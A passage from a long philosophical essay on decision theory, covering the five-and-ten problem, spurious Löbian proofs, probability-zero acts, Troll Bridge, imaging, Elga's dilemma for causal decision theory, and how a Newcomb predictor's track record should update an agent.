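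1. Suppose S has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough will find it and take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this conditional.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can prove S.

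The agent therefore proves S and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. An agent that looks for any proof about the results of its acts, starting with the shortest, will take the $10 here because the straightforward proof is short. But if the same payment rule is stated in an equivalent form that is harder to analyse, the spurious proof may be shorter.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might think they would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief is absurd but harmless, because it still makes the $5 look bad. An absurd belief matters when it is about the better option.

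*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes the agent's certainty about the $5 as "extremely unstable". Suppose the agent understands the payment rule and assigns a probability of one in a billion to taking the $10. Then P(it takes the $10 and gets $10) is also one in a billion, so the ratio of the two is exactly 1. The value of taking the $10 is therefore $10, as it should be. The post uses this fact to construct a version of EDT that always takes the $10, so a tiny amount of doubt looks like an easy remedy.

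### Agents that are never certain

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Only one act will happen, so a sufficiently accurate description of that world gives every other act probability 0. Standard Bayesian agents are also certain of every logical truth, so one that knew its own program and inputs would know its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant add that dropping the assumption of logical certainty doesn't remove the problem, because an agent with limited logical abilities can still work out what it will do.

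The designer can require the agent to be uncertain about which act it will perform. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, do this for an agent that acts repeatedly. They require the agent's model of the world to give positive probability to every act available at each step, since otherwise the agent could not condition on the act while deliberating. They acknowledge that the model then does not match reality, because the agent in fact follows a deterministic policy.

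Pruss's choice between a donut and a year of torture is a counterexample to the claim that people are never certain they won't perform an act, since anyone offered it seems certain not to choose the torture. One could reply that there is still a chance in a trillion of choosing it, through a slip of the tongue or sudden madness. That makes the ratio defined, but the agent then evaluates the torture only by cases in which it has misspoken or gone mad. Torture is bad in those cases too, so the agent still evaluates it correctly, but it may misjudge other options this way.

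Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which evidential decision theory favors the worse of two acts. An agent is almost certain to take the worse act, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. If it took the better act, it would learn that it was damaged and pay a large sum to have itself reset. In the case of the two bills, suppose the reset costs $8. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent ends up with $2, so it prefers the $5. If cosmic rays are the only thing that could make the agent take the $10, the value of taking it is $2 whether their probability is one in ten or one in a trillion.

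In their view, the main fault is therefore that conditioning on an act takes into account whatever could have caused the agent to perform it, even though those causes may be irrelevant to what the act would achieve. The undefined ratio is a lesser fault. I find this the most persuasive diagnosis because it explains why giving the act a positive probability can be enough in one version of the five-and-ten problem but does not help in another.

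Pruss finds a related problem for an agent that is 99% sure it is perfectly rational. If one of two wagers is the wrong choice, choosing it entails that the agent is not perfectly rational. The agent's 1% doubt gives that wager a defined expected value, but this value averages over only the cases in which the agent is not perfectly rational.

Low probabilities cause further trouble when an agent plans many acts at once. Everitt and colleagues extend EDT to a sequence of choices in two ways, by having the agent condition on its next act alone or on its whole policy. If the agent gives each act in a plan a probability of 0.9, a plan of 100 acts has a probability of about 0.00003. An endless policy typically has probability 0, even when each act in it is likely, so Everitt and colleagues give their agent a finite lifetime.

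They also ask whether an agent that conditions on its policy could make rain less likely by planning to do something highly improbable if it rained. On a simple calculation, it seems that it could. Suppose the probability of rain is 1/2, and the agent thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dancing in the street if it rains and a 1 in 2 chance of reading a book if the weather is dry. The probability that the agent follows the policy "dance if it rains, read if it is dry" is 0.0005 + 0.25 = 0.2505, and only the 0.0005 comes from the rainy case. Conditional on the policy, the probability of rain is therefore 0.0005/0.2505, or about 0.002. On this calculation, an agent that hated rain would have a reason to adopt the policy, even though planning to dance does not affect the weather.

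### Whether a deliberating agent has credences about its own acts

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to its options while choosing between them, so the problem of conditioning on an act with probability zero does not arise. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) lists James Joyce and Alan Hájek as opponents of this view.

Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent's probabilities for its own acts play no role in its decision. The agent considers what each act would lead to and how much it would like the result, then picks the act it likes most, however probable that act was. Nobody could discover these probabilities from the agent's choices or preferences.

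Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to argue against assigning credences to the acts an agent is deliberating about. Suppose an agent prefers red wine to white, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it orders red. Because the agent controls the order, it can buy the ticket at any price below $1, order red and make a profit. Its fair price is therefore $1. If credences are fair prices for bets, its credence in ordering red is 1, and Levi takes this to be absolute certainty. White is then no longer a serious possibility, so in Levi's sense it is not an option. The principles of rational choice are supposed to narrow the available options down to the acceptable ones, but here they have nothing left to exclude. Levi would rather give up the credences than accept this result.

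Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, criticises both Spohn's and Levi's arguments. One of his objections, which Levi quotes, is that someone may be willing to buy the ticket and order red as a package, but not to buy the ticket considered by itself. Levi answers that a person who considers the ticket by itself is predicting the order rather than deliberating about it.

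Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, blames the assumption that credences are betting prices. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so. A bet on one's own choice interferes with the choice in a similar way. He also denies that an agent who is certain of choosing rationally must be certain of what it will choose. The agent may need time to work out which option is best, and until then the others remain possible. Hájek replies that if Levi has in mind an ideal agent that sees the answer immediately, that agent doesn't deliberate.

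Hájek thinks it is ordinary for agents to have credences about their own choices. For example, he is more likely to order red wine in a restaurant than red wine followed by port, and even less likely to order a shot of petrol. Following Joyce, he holds that a deliberating agent has better evidence about its choice than any onlooker, because its own will supplies some of that evidence.

Hájek points out that a ban on credences about one's own choices would also rule out credences in other propositions. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 99% accurate, a credence of 0.5 that the million is in the box implies a credence of 0.5 in taking one box. An agent with no credence about its choice could therefore have none about the million. As Hájek notes, CDT needs credences like the one about the million, so the ban would cause trouble for both EDT and CDT.

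*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) accepts many of Hájek's criticisms but argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend what they call a valid core and attribute some of the disagreement to terminology. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, instead explores the idea that just before an agent makes a genuine choice, each of its options must have the same objective chance. An agent that matched its credences to those chances would never assign an option credence 0, but it would have to assign the torture the same credence as the donut.

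Even if Spohn and Levi are right, EDT needs a new account of conditional probability, because the ratio formula requires P(A). If Hájek is right, the agent can use the ratio until it becomes certain. Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation works this way. The agent starts undecided and repeatedly raises its credence in any option that looks better than its current mixture of options. In Pruss's example, an agent at 50–50 expects $2.50, so it raises its credence in leaving the coin fair, which is worth $3. It approaches certainty only as it reaches a decision, and the values of both options are defined along the way. This is a good answer to Pruss's loop for an agent that starts undecided, but not for one that starts certain of taking the $5.

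### Conditional probabilities without the ratio

Hájek prefers primitive conditional probabilities. Pruss mentions them too, since a Popper function can make the probability of heads given loading 1/4 even when loading has probability 0. This is the right number in the coin example, because the example stipulates how the agent would load the coin.

But the axioms do not require the agent to use that number. An agent that is sure of taking the $5 can have a primitive conditional probability of 1 that it gets nothing given that it takes the $10. It then satisfies every axiom and maximises conditional expected utility by taking the $5. The choice of a second prior for a bag with a green ball was arbitrary in the same way, but that agent could still draw the ball and learn more. This agent never tests its belief about the $10, because the belief keeps it from taking the $10.

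Pruss also considers "suppositional" probabilities. The agent would have a separate probability function for each act, describing what to expect on the supposition that it performs the act, and would not derive these functions from its other credences. He is unsure whether we should credit agents with these extra attitudes. Readers of his post suggest similar devices from theories of causation and counterfactual conditionals.

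A comment in the same discussion raises a problem for all of these. If an agent is perfectly rational by nature, loading the coin is impossible for it, not just improbable. Suppose such agents receive a bonus of one cent. The value of loading the coin then depends on whether we hold the agent's nature fixed when we suppose that it does the impossible. If we do, the agent gets the bonus either way, so not loading is worth $3.01 and loading is worth $2.01. If we don't, an agent that loaded the coin would not be perfectly rational and would lose the bonus, so loading is worth only $2.00.

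A cent doesn't affect the choice, but the comment also describes a $10 bonus for agents that are not perfectly rational by nature. If the agent holds its nature fixed, leaving the coin fair is worth $3 and loading it is worth $2. If it lets its nature vary with the act, loading is worth $12 and leaving the coin fair is worth $3. But if a perfectly rational agent would load the coin, loading is no longer evidence that the agent is imperfect, and the $10 no longer counts in its favor.

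### Random exploration

The agent can sometimes try the neglected act and find out what happens, rather than stipulate it. In epsilon-exploration, it takes each act with at least a small probability, epsilon. An agent that repeatedly faced the two bills would eventually take the $10, find itself $10 richer, and revise its belief. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

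The closely related chicken rule requires the agent to perform any act to which it has assigned probability 0. An agent with consistent beliefs never has to apply the rule, because it can't be certain that it won't perform an act when that certainty would make it perform the act.

Real exploration can be harmful, because an agent that explores will sometimes choose the torture over the donut. Abram Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that if there were a button that destroyed the world, the agent would eventually press it. If the agent has a one in 1,000 chance of pressing it at each opportunity, the probability that it has done so after 1,000 opportunities is about 63%.

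An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from harmless exploration, because an act may have different results when it is a rare accident than when it is the agent's normal behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer can judge character perfectly, or can read the applicant's program. The interviewer may fail to predict a theft that results from random exploration, or may overlook it as a one-off. The applicant could then learn that stealing is profitable, even though an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

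### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski that credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a more severe version of the same difficulty. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as exploration, the troll blows up the bridge, an outcome worth −10.

Suppose the agent explores 1% of the time and, when it explores, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to cross. It therefore crosses by exploration with probability 0.005. The agent's expected value conditional on crossing depends on the probability it assigns to crossing deliberately when it does not explore.

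| Credence that it will cross when not exploring | Share of crossings due to exploration | Value of crossing under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −10 |
| 0.001 | 83% | −6.7 |
| 0.01 | 34% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 9.9 |

An agent that expects to stay put calculates a value of −10 for crossing, so it stays put. That value is accurate for the crossings the agent makes, which are all random and all end in an explosion. It is a poor guide to what would happen if the agent decided to cross, because then the bridge would hold. Exploration has made the value defined and given the agent plenty of data, but all of the data come from random crossings.

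One might object that this is unfair, because someone could design a troll to punish almost any method of learning by trial and error. Randomised trials are one of the best ways to discover what causes what, so doing badly in a world that penalises them is hardly a defect in an agent.

Demski largely accepts this about the version in the table, where an agent that starts out confident will cross and keep crossing. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* he proposes two tests for a real Troll Bridge. The agent must refuse to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could cross safely. The troll in the table fails the first test. A harsher troll could also punish anyone who crossed without a record of safe crossings. Every agent would then fail, because nobody could build up a record, but no agent would have a way to cross safely.

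Demski's main example, which he thinks passes both tests, uses an agent that reasons about its own program. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can disprove. It also follows the chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent can then reason as follows.

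1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10. I would then value crossing at −10, which is less than the 0 for staying put.
2. Suppose I cross anyway. I can't have done so because crossing looked better, so the chicken rule must have made me cross.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

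The agent doesn't cross, and it is certain that crossing would have led to an explosion. It would refuse even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, so it isn't weighing a small risk against a large benefit. A version that learns from experience may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 points each time, and then stop when it discovers the proof.

A reader of the post argued that the reasoning is sane, because an agent has good reason not to cross if crossing would show that its logic was broken. The reply under the post uses chess to argue that a player judging a move has to work out its consequences without first assuming that anyone who made it must be mad. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move only because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because the player avoids it. This seems the better view of how to evaluate an act, though it doesn't provide a method. The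 charge of unfairness has some force against the troll example, since nobody is likely to meet such a troll, but the agent damaged by cosmic rays makes the same mistake without a troll.

Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Demski instead proposes that the agent estimate the results of an act separately from what it expects conditional on the act. He claims that he can make a Dutch book against any agent for which the two differ, so he wants them to agree in every situation that actually arises. They could still differ inside the hypothetical reasoning about the bridge. Even supposing the agent had proved that crossing leads to −10, it might estimate the result at 10 and therefore cross. The second step of the proof would then fail, and Löb's theorem would not apply. Demski had not yet worked out how to build such an agent.

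## Causal decision theory and acts that known facts rule out

EDT evaluates an act by what the agent would believe after learning that it had performed the act. CDT evaluates the act by what would happen if the agent performed it. Philosophers call this subjunctive supposition, and it can lead to different conclusions than learning does. Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, illustrates this with *Hamlet*. If we learned that Shakespeare did not write the play, we would conclude that somebody else did. But if we suppose that he had not written it, we conclude that nobody would have.

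### Moving probability to the nearest world

In 1976 David Lewis described a way to calculate with suppositions, known as imaging. A possible world is a complete way that things could be. To image on an act A, the agent moves the probability of each world to the nearest world where it does A. Worlds where it already does A keep their probability. The result is

P(B supposing A) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × (1 if B is true at the A-world nearest to w, otherwise 0)

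For CDT, the nearest world should match the original in whatever the act cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem this includes the contents of the opaque box. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take one box and 99% confident that the million is there. Imaging on taking both boxes gives:

| World | Prior | Supposing it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Million in the box, takes one | 0.99 | 0 |
| Million in the box, takes both | 0 | 0.99 |
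| Box empty, takes one | 0.01 | 0 |
| Box empty, takes both | 0 | 0.01 |

Two-boxing is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, compared with $990,000 for one-boxing. The ratio formula would give 0/0 here, but imaging never divides by the probability of the act.

Pruss's coin is a harder case for simple imaging, which has to pick a single nearest world. If the agent leaves the coin fair, there may be no fact about how it would have landed if the agent had loaded it. Peter Gärdenfors's more general version of imaging, from 1982, can divide a world's probability among several worlds, for example giving 1/4 to heads and 3/4 to tails, but the agent then needs a source for these proportions.

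Schwarz discusses two ways for causal decision theory (CDT) to define the probability of an outcome given an act A. One is to use the objective chance of the outcome given A. This works for the coin, but many propositions seem to have no well-defined chance. The other is to use the agent's own credence in the outcome given both A and a hypothesis K about what A cannot influence, as in Skyrms and Lewis's version of CDT. That credence is again undefined if the agent is certain that they won't do A, which is why Pruss thinks a causal decision theorist "will end up with the same problem".

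Imaging also has difficulty with an agent that cannot load the coin because it is perfectly rational by nature. There may be no possible world where this agent loads the coin, in which case the probability has nowhere to move. But an agent that merely knows it won't load the coin can still consider worlds where it does.

### Betting on the past and the laws

Imaging can also give positive probability to combinations of facts that the agent has ruled out. Arif Ahmed showed this with bets about determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens at every other time.

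Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents one of these bets with an agent that is certain of determinism and can raise its arm or keep it down. Let Y be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that the arm stays down. The payoffs are:

| | Y is true | Y is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

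The agent knows that Y is true exactly when it keeps its arm down. It will therefore lose $1 if it raises the arm and win $1 if it doesn't. Ahmed and Kment think it should keep the arm down, and EDT implies the same.

But the agent can't influence yesterday or the laws, so CDT uses the same credence in Y for both acts. Raising the arm then looks $9 better, whatever that credence is. If it is 1/2, raising the arm has an expected value of $4.50, and keeping it down −$4.50. The worlds show why:

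| World | Prior | Supposing the arm goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Y true, arm up | 0 | 1/2 |
| Y true, arm down | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y false, arm up | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y false, arm down | 0 | 0 |

Half of the probability ends up on a world where the arm goes up even though the past and the actual laws guaranteed that it would stay down. The agent had given this combination probability 0. Both acts had positive probability, so the agent could not have detected the problem from an undefined ratio.

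On Lewis's account of nearness, such a world has the same past as ours until shortly before the act. A small violation of our laws, which Lewis called a miracle, then allows the arm to go up. Cian Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past differ slightly, all the way back to the beginning of the universe.

*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) adapts two of Ahmed's bets to show that either choice causes trouble. In both bets, the agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. In the second bet, the agent is also certain that the universe began in a particular state c.

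| | As the agent believes | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

In one decision, "as the agent believes" means that there is no miracle, and in the other it means that the universe began in state c. The agent should obviously take bet a both times. But suppose it accepts Lewis's account and is betting on miracles. If it takes bet a, it expects $10 but thinks that taking b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If it takes bet b, it expects $1 but thinks that a would have paid $0. Bet b looks $1 better in both cases, so CDT recommends it. If the agent accepts Dorr's account instead, it chooses b by the same reasoning when betting on the initial state.

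### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that for a wide class of theories, no account of supposition can get both kinds of bet right if the theory also recommends two-boxing.

Elga's agent has a credence above 1/2 in D, a deterministic theory of the laws. In the bet on the laws, raising its hand wins the agent a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. The agent cares only about the prize, so it should raise its hand.

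The other problem concerns H, the proposition that D and the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 together entail that the agent raises its hand now. With Newcomb's usual amounts, the payoffs are:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

H corresponds to the million being in the opaque box. The agent cannot influence the world in 1900, and keeping its hand down pays $1,000 more whether H is true or false. A causal decision theorist should therefore keep the hand down, for the same reason they would take both boxes.

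The proof covers every theory that evaluates an act by its expected value under a supposition, as long as the credences under that supposition obey the rules of probability and give the act probability 1. Conditioning and imaging both qualify. The agent has the same credences in both problems. If D is true, H must be true if the hand goes up and false if it stays down. Elga's algebra then amounts to the following argument.

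1. To recommend raising the hand in the bet on the laws, a theory must make D more probable supposing the hand is up than not-D is supposing the hand is down.
2. Supposing the hand is up, H is at least as probable as D, because D now entails H.
3. Supposing the hand is down, H is at most as probable as not-D, because D now excludes H.
4. So H is more probable supposing the hand is up than supposing it is down.
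5. But to recommend keeping the hand down however large the main prize is, a theory must not make H more probable supposing the hand is up.

For example, if D has probability 0.8 on both suppositions, H has a probability of at least 0.8 with the hand up and at most 0.2 with it down. In the Newcomb problem, raising the hand is then worth at least $800,000, and keeping it down is worth at most $201,000.

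A causal decision theorist would like to hold both D and H fixed, since the agent can influence neither. Elga shows that this is impossible if the agent's credence in D is above 1/2. Supposing the hand is up, D can be no more probable than H. Supposing it is down, D can be no more probable than not-H. If neither supposition changed the probability of D or H, both limits would apply at once, and the probability of D would be at most 1/2. So a theory that holds the past fixed has to let the laws vary and gets the bet on the laws wrong, while one that holds the laws fixed has to let the past vary and gets the Newcomb problem wrong.

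Elga sets aside acts with probability 0 as a separate technicality, so defining more conditional probabilities would not remove the dilemma. He leaves open whether to give up the verdict on the laws, the verdict on the Newcomb problem, or the assumption that a correct theory evaluates acts by supposition in this way.

### Replies to the dilemma

Kment rejects the Newcomb verdict. He thinks an agent should evaluate each act by assuming that the act is compatible with every fact the agent's decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. In the arm-raising bet, raising the arm is compatible with those facts only if Y is false, so raising it is worth −$1. Keeping it down is worth $1 by the same reasoning.

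Kment's theory therefore agrees with EDT if the agent is certain that unaffected facts determine its act, and with CDT if the agent is certain that they don't. Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate and the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the million being in the box. If the agent thinks unaffected facts make one of the choices 99.99% likely but leave both possible, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If it is certain that those facts determine the choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment answers that the credences behind these values also jump, because the agent now evaluates each act only in cases where it could occur. That explains the jump, but it seems odd that moving from a chance of 0.9999 to certainty should change the expected value of each act by $490,000.

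Kment's theory also departs from the verdict on the laws in some cases. He describes an agent that wants only to say something true about a theory L and has these credences:

| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and the past determines that the agent will deny it | 0.6 |
| L is true, and the past determines that the agent will assert it | 0.1 |
| L is false, and the agent could do either | 0.3 |

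To evaluate asserting L, the agent ignores the first hypothesis, which leaves L with probability 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. To evaluate denying L, it ignores the second, which leaves not-L with probability 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. It should therefore deny L, although it is 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this verdict plausible on reflection, but it is a serious drawback of the approach, even though the approach gets the other bets right.

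James Joyce has suggested that an agent whose act is determined has no real decision to make. On this view, an agent should consider only the cases where determinism is false. Kment objects with a choice between two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. An agent that considered only the cases where determinism is false would choose the second bet, even if it was nearly certain that determinism was true.

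In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts both of Elga's verdicts but rejects the assumption that the agent acts on the same credences in the two problems. The agent starts with the same credences in both, but deliberation can change them.

Fusco illustrates this with an agent in Hoboken who can stay or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the trip. If the agent starts out 75% confident that she predicted staying, CDT values staying at $7.50 and the trip at $3.75. As the agent heads for Secaucus, their confidence that the money is there rises, and once it passes 40%, CDT favors the trip. So whichever act the agent settles on can look best by the time they act. Skyrms's model would keep this agent in Hoboken because they start closer to that choice, but Fusco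 would allow either.

In the bet on the laws, Fusco's agent moves towards raising its hand and becomes confident that D predicted this. In the Newcomb problem, it moves towards keeping its hand down and becomes confident that D predicted that. Elga's proof uses a single set of credences, so it does not show that these two choices are inconsistent. If the agent faces both problems at once, their payoffs add up to a new problem. If keeping the hand down pays $1,000, raising it can be the better choice when $2,000 is at stake on the laws, but not when only $100 is.

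The change in credences does not seem to be enough. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will raise its hand and is 90% confident in D. To evaluate keeping its hand down, it still cannot hold both the laws and the past fixed. If it holds the past fixed, D becomes false in nearly every world where it was true, so betting against D looks almost certain to win. The agent must therefore hold the laws fixed to get the first verdict, but hold the past fixed in the Newcomb problem. This is close to another option that Elga lists, in which the kind of supposition depends on the decision. He notes that nobody has explained how to choose the right kind in general, especially for problems that combine the two cases.

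Gallow holds both the laws and the past fixed. To do so, he rejects the principle that if Q and R would each be true if the agent acted differently, and together they entail S, then S would be true as well. He can then say that the laws would have been the same and that the past would have been the same, without concluding that the agent would still have acted as it did.

Gallow supports this with models whose equations represent causal influence. To suppose a different bet, we change the bet's variable and recalculate only what depends on it. The bet doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs or how the universe began, so both stay the same. Under CDT, bet a is then worth $10 and bet b is worth $1 in both of his decisions.

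This conflicts with one of Elga's three premises, the one about supposition, because credences that hold both D and H fixed would break the rules of probability. The problem appears when a bet depends on the past and the laws together. Suppose a ticket pays if either the past or the laws differ from what they actually are. On the supposition that the agent acts differently, each would stay the same, so the ticket looks worthless. But under determinism, they can't both stay the same if the act changes, so the ticket looks certain to pay.

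### When supposing collapses into learning

All these replies try to preserve a difference between supposing an act and learning about it, but a plausible amendment to CDT removes that difference. Andy Egan proposed a case in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She may have a brain lesion that makes people both murderous and bad at aiming, but she thinks she probably doesn't have it and probably won't shoot. She is therefore confident that if she shot, she would hit him, and CDT recommends shooting. But if she learned that she was going to shoot, she would conclude that she probably had the lesion and would miss.

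Egan argues that Mary should evaluate shooting with the causal beliefs she would have after learning that she shoots. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, examines a result by Allan Gibbard and William Harper that makes trouble for this proposal. Let C be the conditional "if the agent did A, then S would be true". The result needs four assumptions:

1. The agent's credences obey the rules of probability.
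2. If A and C are both true, then S is true.
3. Either S would be true if the agent did A, or not-S would be. This principle is known as conditional excluded middle.
4. When the agent learns that it has done A, it conditions on A.

Suppose the agent does A. If C is true, then so is S, by the second assumption. If S is true, then "if the agent did A, S would be false" cannot be true, so C must be true by the third. Given A, then, C and S are true in exactly the same cases, and

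P(C given A) = P(C and A) / P(A) = P(S and A) / P(A) = P(S given A)

After the agent learns its act, its credence in the counterfactual is therefore the ordinary conditional probability that EDT uses. If Mary evaluates each act this way, she doesn't shoot, but the same method recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. Egan wanted a theory that recommends not shooting but still recommends taking both boxes.

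The collapse happens because the agent evaluates each act with a different set of credences. If it used the same new credences for both acts, two-boxing would still have the higher expected utility. More generally, Schwarz states that the probability of B supposing A equals the probability of B given A exactly when learning A would leave the probability of B supposing A unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, learning that one takes both boxes reduces one's confidence that the opaque box contains the million, so ordinary CDT and EDT disagree.

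Conditional excluded middle is controversial because it implies there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Lewis avoided this implication by using conditionals about chances, such as "if the agent tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be 1/2". Fusco uses a weaker and more plausible version of the principle to prove that a similar collapse occurs with these conditionals.

A causal decision theorist could conclude that Egan's proposal was really a form of EDT and refuse to evaluate acts that way. Fusco prefers to question whether conditioning is the right way to learn conditionals about chance. She compares these conditionals to the statement that it might rain. Someone who accepts that statement should then have a credence in rain above 0, even if it was 0 before, and conditioning cannot raise a credence from 0.

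The proof divides by P(A), so it doesn't cover an act that the agent is certain not to perform. Primitive conditional probabilities extend it to such acts, because C and S still agree wherever A is true. Egan's proposal would then bring back the five-and-ten problem, because an agent with an absurd conditional belief about taking the $10 would be equally certain of "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" given that act. Ordinary CDT uses the agent's current credence in that conditional, which is 0 if the agent understands that it can pick up the $10.

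## What a predictor's record should teach an agent in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the agent is supposed to know that the predictor is nearly always right and that its own choice has no effect on the contents of the opaque box. A real agent would have to learn both from experience, and evidence that the predictor is accurate can also be evidence that the choice does affect the contents. One would see a long run of correct predictions if the predictor were a brilliant psychologist, but also if a hidden trapdoor removed the million whenever somebody took both boxes.

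Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, describes a being that has often predicted the agent's choices correctly and, as far as the agent knows, has never been wrong. It has also been right about many similar people who faced the same two boxes. *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that two-boxers see such a record as the work of an impressive psychologist, while one-boxers think it goes beyond ordinary psychology. If so, part of their disagreement is about evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to that part.

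Suppose the agent considers three hypotheses:

- Luck: the predictor guesses, and is right half the time.
- Prediction: the predictor works out what people will choose and fills the box beforehand. It is always right, but the choice has no influence on the contents.
- Trick: the choice itself fixes the contents, through a trapdoor or perhaps by affecting the past. The box then always matches the choice.

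### The two thresholds

Let r be the accuracy the agent expects of the predictor, the same for both choices. EDT recommends one box if r × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which requires r > 0.5005. If the agent's choice is not evidence about which hypothesis is true, r is half the probability of luck plus the probabilities of prediction and the trick. It exceeds 0.5005 when the probabilities of prediction and the trick add up to more than 0.001.

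For CDT, let t be the agent's credence in the trick, and let m be its credence that the million is in the box if there is no trick. Then

U(one box) = t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × m × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = t × $1,000 + (1 − t) × (m × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms with m and leaves t × $1,000,000 − $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking one box if t is above 0.001, whatever the agent expects to do.

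So EDT takes one box when the probability that the record is more than luck exceeds one in 1,000, and CDT does so when the probability of a trick exceeds the same threshold. The threshold is the ratio of the two prizes, $1,000 to $1,000,000. If the transparent box held $100,000, both thresholds would be one in ten.

### Ten predictions and seventeen

Suppose the agent starts with a credence of one in a million that the predictor can really predict, one in a hundred million that it is using the trick, and the rest that it is just lucky. Each correct prediction is twice as probable under either of the first two hypotheses as under luck.

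| Correct predictions in a row | Luck | Prediction | Trick | EDT takes | CDT takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ≈ 1 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | Both | Both |
| 9 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | Both | Both |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.00102 | 0.00001 | One | Both |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.061 | 0.0006 | One | Both |
| 17 | 0.88 | 0.116 | 0.0012 | One | One |
| 30 | 0.0009 | 0.989 | 0.0099 | One | One |

EDT switches to taking one box after 10 correct predictions, and CDT after 17. After 10 predictions the agent is still 99.9% sure that the predictor has been lucky, and after 17 it is still 88% sure. But the million is so much larger than the $1,000 that even a small chance of securing it by taking one box justifies the switch.

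If the trick's prior is instead 10^−10, CDT never switches to one-boxing. Prediction is then 10,000 times as probable as the trick, and no run of successes can change that ratio, because the successes are equally probable under both hypotheses, as Mrs Stewart's score was under telepathy and deception. The trick's probability therefore never rises above about 0.0001, so the chance of a trick adds at most $100 to the value of one-boxing, which is less than the $1,000 the agent would give up. CDT also never switches if the trick's prior is 0. EDT still switches after 10 predictions in both cases, because its recommendation does not depend on why the record is good.

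In the long run, CDT recommends taking one box only if the trick is more than 1/999 as probable as prediction. An agent who is more sceptical about prediction can therefore have more reason, under CDT, to take one box. Suppose an agent still gives the trick a probability of 10^−10 but gives prediction 10^−8 instead of one in a million. The trick is now a hundredth as probable as prediction, and CDT switches to taking one box after 24 successes.

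The calculation assumes that prediction and the trick are equally accurate. If a genuine predictor would be right 99% of the time and the trick never fails, each success slightly favours the trick. An agent that gave the trick a prior probability of 10^−10 would switch after 230 successes in a row. One mistake would rule out an infallible trick. In the LessWrong post, the two-boxer treats the predictor's errors as confirmation that it is an ordinary physical system. Those errors are weak evidence of that, since a trapdoor can jam as easily as a psychologist can misjudge someone.

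### Good records that should not persuade the agent

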